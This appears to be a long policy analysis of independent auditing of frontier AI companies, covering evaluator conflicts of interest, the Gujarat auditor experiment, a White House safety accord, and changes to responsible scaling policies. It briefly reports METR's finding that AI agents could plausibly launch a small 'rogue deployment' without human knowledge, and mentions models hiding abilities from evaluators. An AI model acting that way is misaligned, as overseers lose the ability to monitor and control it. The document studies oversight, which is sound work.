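Career and personal ties can affect an evaluator's judgement even when the organisation has no financial ties to the company. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, has said that METR needs researchers who might otherwise work at AI companies and must compete with those companies' salaries. Some of these researchers may later want a job at a company they have assessed, or may have friends there. A ban on moving between AI companies and evaluators would remove some conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know where a company's safety argument is likely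 to be weak.

Closer access may strengthen these personal ties. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work in the building can overhear problems that nobody would have put in a report, but they also socialise with the people they are assessing.

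Bank supervisors have stationed examiners inside banks for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners inside the largest banks had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. An evaluator whom an AI company can ask to leave will probably find it harder to be blunt than those examiners did, since they worked for a public authority with legal powers.

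### What METR admits about its 2026 pilot

METR has been unusually open about these pressures. It wrote in its report on the early 2026 pilot with four companies that its work relied on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting the companies' redactions. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It had also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

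Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is ordinary good practice, but an evaluator may do it unevenly, keeping a doubtful claim that makes a company look good and dropping an equally doubtful one that makes it look bad. METR has not published the claims it left out, so readers cannot check whether it did this.

The decision to avoid comparisons probably harmed the public more. If one company monitored its AI agents much less carefully than the other three, its customers and regulators would want to know. A comparison would also have pressured the weakest company to catch up. But it would have given that company a strong reason to refuse the next assessment, and METR had already let participants withdraw without public notice.

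METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these compromises. Its main finding partly supports this position. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment hard to shut down, though it expected that to become more plausible within months. An evaluator serving the companies' interests would have had little reason to publish this. However, the warning covered four companies together without singling any out, so each could accept it more easily than a warning about itself.

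METR has also criticised individual companies, stating publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR's terms with companies have improved. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and did not consider that work an audit. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, it had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

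These improvements suggest that an evaluator with a good reputation can negotiate better terms, though each company still chooses whether to accept them. An evaluator that is less well regarded and needs the work more may not be able to negotiate the same terms.

### Different rules on funding

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a large number of free tokens from them. Tokens are the pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of a model. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so if a company stopped providing them, much of METR's other work would become more expensive. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot resolve.

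METR's rule on individual donors has become stricter. Barnes earlier said METR was open to donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. This closes a fairly important gap, because many of these employees own shares in their employer. An evaluator that relied on their donations would risk losing more donors if its report hurt the share price.

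Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. Charging clients could support a larger profession than donations can, and Apollo compares the future of AI evaluation to established industries that work this way.

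OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside evaluators, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline the compensation. The promise rules out paying for favourable results, but OpenAI still decides whom to hire for the next model. A stronger promise would commit OpenAI to hiring an evaluator for several releases in advance, so that the evaluator could write a harsh report on one model without losing the next contract.

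Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, relies mainly on donations but also works for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It prefers projects with public results and considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. This gives it a financial interest that doesn't depend on any single contract, because an index of how fast AI is improving can affect the value of those stocks.

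The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that often criticises the industry, accepts no corporate donations. This is easier for it than for an evaluator because it mostly studies companies' power and public policy, which doesn't require early access to their models.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Remaining ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free tokens and access to unreleased models |
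| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that do not depend on the result | Access to models and the hope of further contracts |
| Epoch AI | Fees for some projects | Further contracts and investments in AI stocks |
| AI Now Institute | None | Few, because its research needs little cooperation |

Donations can bring conflicts too. Epoch AI's largest listed donor, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has given it about $48 million since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. An organisation with one dominant donor has to care what that donor thinks. Donors may also own part of the industry, so an evaluator that refuses all company money can still have a supporter who would gain from a company's success. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, has given money to Epoch AI. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have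 brought money to both Epoch AI and METR. Nothing suggests that Tallinn has tried to influence their work on Anthropic, and he has long funded research into the dangers of AI.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch AI's work with OpenAI led to a public argument over FrontierMath, a mathematics test. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the test, which contained several hundred original problems, many of which could take a specialist hours. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent.

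At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and several contributors said they had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally with Epoch not to train its models on this material, but outsiders could not confirm that it had kept the agreement.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in January 2025 and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. If the mathematicians had known who was paying and who would see their work, they could have decided for themselves whether to take part, and some might have refused.

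No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Epoch AI also tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and published a less impressive result, with the model solving about 10 per cent of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI's announcement was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power, on a different set of problems.

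The funding affected what Epoch AI disclosed more clearly than how it scored the model. Disclosure alone could have prevented most of the damage. Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, although it may leave projects worth less than $30,000 off its public list. It has continued to work with OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026.

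### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Much stronger evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where many industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must send the environmental regulator an annual audit. For years each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan suspected that plants were paying for favourable audits, and tested another arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

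Researchers working with the regulator studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

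Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles such as soot and dust, while the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were not honest measurements.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions varied, so this was a modest change.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, which makes sense because they had the most to fear from an honest report.

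Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant they audited had not chosen and paid them. Incentives therefore explain at least part of the false reporting, so an AI company still needs good rules even if it hires people of excellent character.

The experiment cannot show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. If they had assigned auditors randomly without repeating any measurements, the auditors might have been lazy instead of beholden to the companies they audited. Repeat measurements might have caught false readings without central payment, but an honest auditor could still have lost clients.

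### How far the result carries over to AI

Like a factory auditor, an AI evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to please the company that awards it. But a factory auditor can measure the dust in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure. If two of them reach different conclusions about whether a model is deceptive, one may have made a mistake, or both may have accurately reported the results of different tests.

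Repeat checks would work best for the parts of an audit with clear answers. A second evaluator could rerun a random 10 per cent of the first evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, as long as the company kept that version available. It could also check whether the company had put in place the safeguards it promised. Neither check would settle whether the tests were hard enough, or whether the company's overall argument about risk was convincing.

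Random assignment would be harder to use for AI companies because there are few suitable auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms that could sample their air and water. Six companies signed the White House accord, and few organisations have the expertise and security to examine their unreleased models. If only three could do the work, a random draw would give each a one-in-three chance of getting the same company again the next year. The company would have less control over who evaluates it, but the evaluator would still expect to need its cooperation.

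A central pool could work even with few evaluators. Suppose each of the six companies paid $5 million a year into a pool managed by an independent body. The $30 million would pay for audits regardless of what they found, and a company could not reduce an evaluator's income by complaining about its report. The six could still try to influence the independent body, so it would need members they did not choose.

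However, the pool would not secure evaluators' access to AI companies. Gujarat's plants were legally required to undergo audits, while an AI company can leave a voluntary arrangement. The regulator in Gujarat also received the reports and could penalise polluters. Without such a power, more truthful audits might produce less change than they did in Gujarat, especially if the companies kept the findings private.

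### What the White House accord requires

President Trump and executives from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The two-page document describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess those controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

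The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date they must announce plans for technical controls, including ways to stop models from accessing computer systems unexpectedly. The commitment on board oversight is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carried a Reuters report, quoted the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

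Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Its minimum internal standards are not due until a month later, so an auditor that started immediately might have little to audit the company against. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would also let a company hire someone who tests models but never concludes whether the company met stated criteria.

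The accord does little to address the incentives that caused trouble in Gujarat.

| Question | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's reformed system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The company that hires the auditor |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Nobody, routinely | Independent engineers, on a random sample | No outside body |
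| Who receives the report? | The regulator | The regulator | A committee of the company's board |

The accord is weaker in one respect than Gujarat's old system, where the regulator at least received the audits. A board committee has more authority over an AI company than an outside evaluator does, and members who are independent of the managers may well act on a worrying report. But if the committee accepts the risk, customers and officials may never learn about the report.

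The accord is still better than no external check, and it places similar expectations on all six companies at once. A company that wanted people to trust its audit could also publish the auditor's findings and accept a randomly chosen auditor, since the accord prevents neither.

### Who counts as a qualified auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves this question open, along with what independence requires and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to examine only a few safety controls and then issues a favourable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. If the evaluator had also helped design those controls, it would be judging its own work.

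Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. An executive at A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. Both firms would benefit from rules that favoured established auditors. A strict accreditation requirement might exclude a small non-profit that understands AI models very well but has never audited a company's finances or data security.

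The experience in Gujarat supports much of their criticism, but their self-interest may help explain which remedies they emphasise. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality. All of these would help, but an AI company could still choose and pay its auditor. Random assignment and central payment would address that more directly, though they would somewhat disadvantage firms that are good at winning clients.

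Desai also notes that technical evaluators can recognise when a model is hiding an ability, while professional auditors know how to trace a company's claim back to its records. An audit of a safety framework needs both skills. One solution would be a joint team, provided that the firm with the commercial relationship did not have the final say over the technical findings.

### Illinois's annual audits

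Illinois has gone further than the White House by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

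If the law requires audits, a company cannot avoid them by ending its relationship with one evaluator. An annual schedule also avoids the rush before a launch, as METR's pilot did. Auditors can hire and train people if they know the work will continue next year.

But compulsory audits are not necessarily independent. Gujarat also required audits, and the requirement created a steady market for false readings. Illinois may have the same problem if AI developers can choose the most agreeable qualified firm. The state could reduce the risk by checking a random sample of audits itself, or by requiring developers to explain why they replaced an auditor, which would make it awkward to drop a firm right after a critical report.

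The law's effect also depends on what the auditor must check. An audit limited to a developer's own safety framework would give the developer a reason to promise less in it.

### Who should write the standards?

The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Amodei had proposed common standards among the leading companies two weeks earlier, and suggested that a global standards body might one day help governments test models before release. The companies know more than anyone about how their systems work, so standards written without them would probably miss important risks or require impossible tests. But if the companies write the standards alone, even a completely independent auditor will be checking them against rules they chose for themselves.

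Under a comparable arrangement, the American accounting profession largely supervised itself until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the Enron scandal. The law created a public board, funded by fees on listed companies, to set standards for those companies' auditors and inspect their work. Companies still hire their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors chooses them. The accord includes a similar committee but no outside inspections.

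An AI standards body could start with rules on auditor independence, before it has a complete definition of safety. It could require auditors to disclose every payment from the company they are auditing over the past three years, decide which findings a company may redact, and bar an auditor's staff from taking a job at a company for a set period after assessing it. These rules would not require agreement on how dangerous AI is, and outsiders could check whether most of them were being followed.

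*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan, developed by Miles Brundage and a large group of colleagues. Brundage is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded a non-profit to promote AI audits. The plan has four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Customers could then see how much scrutiny a favourable conclusion was based on.

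The levels could also make weak audits easier to recognise. A company that hired its auditor on 31 December and gave it two weeks with selected documents could still announce that it had passed, but could not honestly claim the highest level. Someone would have to check such claims, and an auditor who wanted the company's business next year would have a conflict of interest.

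## How do outside proposals become company policy, and do they last?

Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels are still only a proposal, but companies have adopted an earlier outside proposal. In 2023 a small non-profit suggested that AI companies should strengthen their safeguards as tests showed their models becoming more dangerous. Within about two years, a dozen companies had published policies based on that idea, and European and Californian rules required something similar. In 2026, however, the first company to adopt the idea dropped the most demanding part of its policy, a promise to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

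### From a non-profit's draft to state law

The non-profit was ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out what a company's policy should contain. The company should name the dangerous abilities that its current protections could not handle, the protections it would need, and the tests that would give early warning. It should also promise to pause further development if a model develops those abilities before the protections are ready, and explain how outsiders can check that it is following the policy.

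Suppose tests show that a company's model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Under METR's proposal, the company could not use the model, even internally, until it could reliably prevent that kind of help. If the company also could not stop thieves from copying the model, it would have to stop developing other models with the same ability until its security improved.

METR hoped to win over both people who feared a catastrophe and people who thought those fears were overblown. The first group would get a pause if the tests found dangerous abilities, while the second would expect the tests to find nothing and work to continue. This bargain only works if the tests are accurate, and METR acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new.

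Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the idea, because the two organisations had already been working together. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration", and when it announced the policy, it also credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework.

Companies rarely acknowledge an outsider's influence so directly. But Anthropic had a reason to give credit, since doing so made its policy look less self-serving, and it might have written a similar policy without that influence. The British government was also calling for "responsible capability scaling", which Anthropic welcomed in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

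Anthropic's version was more specific than METR's outline. The company grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on American rules for handling dangerous germs, and put its model Claude 2 at level 2. It defined level 3 in detail and promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. It also promised to test its models every three months and whenever the effective computing power used to train them (a measure that accounts for better training methods) grew fourfold.

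OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for both, but METR had been consulting several organisations, so it may have influenced the two companies directly.

Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. In July 2025 the European Commission published its code of practice, which asks companies to send their frameworks to its AI Office. Companies can follow the code to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission can enforce with fines. METR now has a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

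California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

| Text | Who wrote it | What happens if safeguards fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | A non-profit | The company pauses development |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | The company, with METR's advice | The company pauses training or delays release |
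| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | The company | No release if the remaining risk is above "medium", and no further development if it is above "high" |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 | The company | The company halts work or takes extra precautions |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Two governments and the companies | The company does not develop or deploy the model |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent experts, for the Commission | The company does not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
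| SB 53, 2025 | California's legislature | Whatever the company's own framework provides |

California now requires AI companies to publish their safety policies, but lets each company decide when, if ever, it would stop developing or releasing a model. This was probably the easiest version of the law to pass, because legislators did not have to agree on which AI abilities were too dangerous.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

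Anthropic had loosened its policy in smaller ways before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that its staff had had to rush to meet the shorter one. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It also added requirements, including a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, but to make them it only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and get its own board's approval.

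The revision of 24 February 2026 went much further. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

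The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic must wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

But suppose Anthropic and one rival are each about to finish a highly capable model, and neither can show that its model is safe. Anthropic has no lead and its rival has no strong safeguards, so neither commitment applies. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to stop unless it used an exception. Under the new wording, it may continue, although Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

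The old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI.

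METR's proposal had also allowed a company to continue because of reckless rivals, but on stricter terms. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy keeps part of this condition. If the company relies heavily on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

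### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if it stopped development while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

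Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added that the strongest security its higher levels might require was currently impossible without help from governments, which had moved slowly on AI safety.

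Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its model had not reached a threshold, because reaching one could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth much. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, worrying that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a dangerous model and that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. A pause would also have shown the public how serious the company thought the danger was, which another published report is unlikely to do.

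They became more positive after studying the details. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it would not honour, and they noted that it had not weakened any existing safeguard. Both points are fair, but a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still applies when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had been tested. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

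Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, had helped METR with the wording of its 2023 proposal, so the change did not come from people who disliked METR's idea. His move to Anthropic shows how people can bring an outside group's proposals into a company, but the company still rewrote this one.

### New reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. Williams and Freund considered both valuable but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

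The new policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers could not judge the conclusions. The bar for "highly capable" is very high; for AI research, it means that the model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may criticise anything as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

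Anthropic originally chose its reviewers after consulting the board and the trust. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review itself and approve the reviewers. The policy also requires a separate outside check, roughly once a year, on whether the company followed its main procedures. That check is closer to an audit, but it does not cover whether the models are safe.

In November 2026 the company told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. The rule on outside review originally applied to reports on particular models, so meeting the threshold on a forecast might not trigger it. METR has been reviewing the reports anyway.

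The reports have revealed at least one serious lapse. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The policy promises to maintain such filters, though it allows exemptions for trusted users. Outsiders might never have learned of the gap if Anthropic had not been required to publish a report.

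Anthropic has also met some of its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who had tried to defeat its biological weapons filters for rewards. The goal was demanding, but Anthropic set it and also decided that it had been met.

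Anthropic held back new models nine months after dropping its promise to pause. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development, which was also the purpose of the original promise. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to improve later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) called this delay inadequate. A company may be willing to pause without having promised to, but outsiders then have no agreed standard for judging whether it paused soon enough or long enough.

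### Did companies keep their 2023 and 2024 promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration began securing in July 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses, and used only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

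The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, got 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half made no models that produce either, and most of these companies received full marks automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

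The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would get a zero. They also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but companies have an obvious commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories explain what they did differently because of a commitment, which would help to separate changes from existing practice.

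Publishing a framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check. METR's *Updates* includes a list of published frameworks, first posted in February 2025, that names eight of the original 16 signatories, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. A few others, such as the South Korean company Naver, had also published one.

In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and none scored above 35 per cent. The low scores are evidence that the frameworks are weak, but not necessarily that companies broke their promises, because SaferAI's criteria were much stricter than the Seoul commitments.

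### Joint bodies

Outsiders can also try to change industry practice by joining a body that several companies belong to. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, brings companies together with universities and campaign groups. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in October 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. This is only one member's view, but Access Now had seen the partnership from the inside and gained little by leaving.

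The partnership has since written more specific guidance, including a 2023 framework on AI-generated media. Supporters of that framework, among them OpenAI and Adobe, have published case studies of how they applied it. Outsiders can examine these case studies, though the companies write them and choose what to include.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. Its members can share details that they would not give to a campaign group, but it is poorly placed to criticise them because they fund it.

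Those six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that the forum improved their conduct, because all six were also in the first group to sign the White House commitments, and they include some of the richest companies in the industry. The study also gave companies credit for sharing information about risks largely because they belonged to the forum.

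In April 2024, Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a group that works on responsible technology, announced commitments from ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data, test their models for the ability to produce it, and publish their progress.

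Thorn had several advantages over groups that ask for limits on AI in general. Hardly anyone defends child sexual abuse material, and possessing it is already a crime, so companies would have found it hard to explain a refusal. Four months earlier, Stanford researchers had found more than 1,000 such images through LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. This gave companies a strong reason of their own to check their data.

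Thorn later published progress reports, including early ones on two smaller companies, Civitai and Metaphysic. This is more follow-up than most voluntary commitments receive, but the reports rely heavily on what the companies tell Thorn. Another limit appears in the study by Wang and colleagues, who credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with Thorn and a national centre for missing children, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the company from detecting some abuse.

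### Why companies adopt outside drafts

An outside draft saves a company work. METR offered sample wording for each part of a policy and already had experience testing whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Anthropic consulted METR on those tests, which would have taken the company longer to develop alone.

A draft from a respected outsider is also more credible. People may suspect that a company writing its own rules chose the easiest ones, and that accusation is harder to defend when the company names METR or Thorn as a partner. If the company later weakens the rules, however, people who have not read the new version may still trust it because of the partner's name.

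Competition for staff can spread a policy from one company to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them (Amodei, 2026). He writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account and he gives no figures, but it suggests that an outsider may be able to influence several companies by persuading one that competes with the others for staff.

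Companies also use voluntary rules to influence the law. Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would inform legislation, and it now counts SB 53 and the EU code as successes. But officials may decide that voluntary policies make legislation unnecessary. Some readers of METR's proposal worried about this, and in October 2023 METR amended the text to stress that it did not intend such policies to replace regulation.

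### What makes a promise hard to drop?

Precise wording makes a broken promise easier to see. Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, so the company could tell that it had completed one round three days late, which it admitted in 2024. By contrast, companies agreed in the 2023 White House commitments to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which almost any company could claim to have done.

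Public reporting lets people outside a company notice when it breaks a promise. It works best when the company must publish on a schedule, since otherwise it can stay silent when it falls short. But a company can still change a promise, however precise or public it is. After Anthropic missed its three-month deadline by three days, it extended the deadline to six months.

A law can stop a company from ignoring its own policy but may allow it to rewrite that policy. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish any important change to their framework within 30 days and give their reasons. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in the company's better-known policy.

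An outside group that wants its proposal to last should find out which document the law covers and try to get the important wording into it. It could also ask for limits on later changes, such as a waiting period or the advance notice that California obtained from OpenAI about its safety committee. Anthropic published its new policy on the day it took effect, so critics could object only after the company had decided.

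## Do ratings, open letters and public campaigns change company behaviour?

Critics who learn of a decision too late to prevent it can still embarrass the company by publishing a score, organising an open letter or protesting outside its office, all without its permission. Companies have fixed specific faults that outsiders measured and published, and for a while they disclosed more when researchers scored their disclosure. But no letter or protest is known to have led one of the biggest AI companies to stop developing more powerful models.

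### The Gender Shades audit

The best-measured case is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. It tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results and then published them with the companies' names.

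*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
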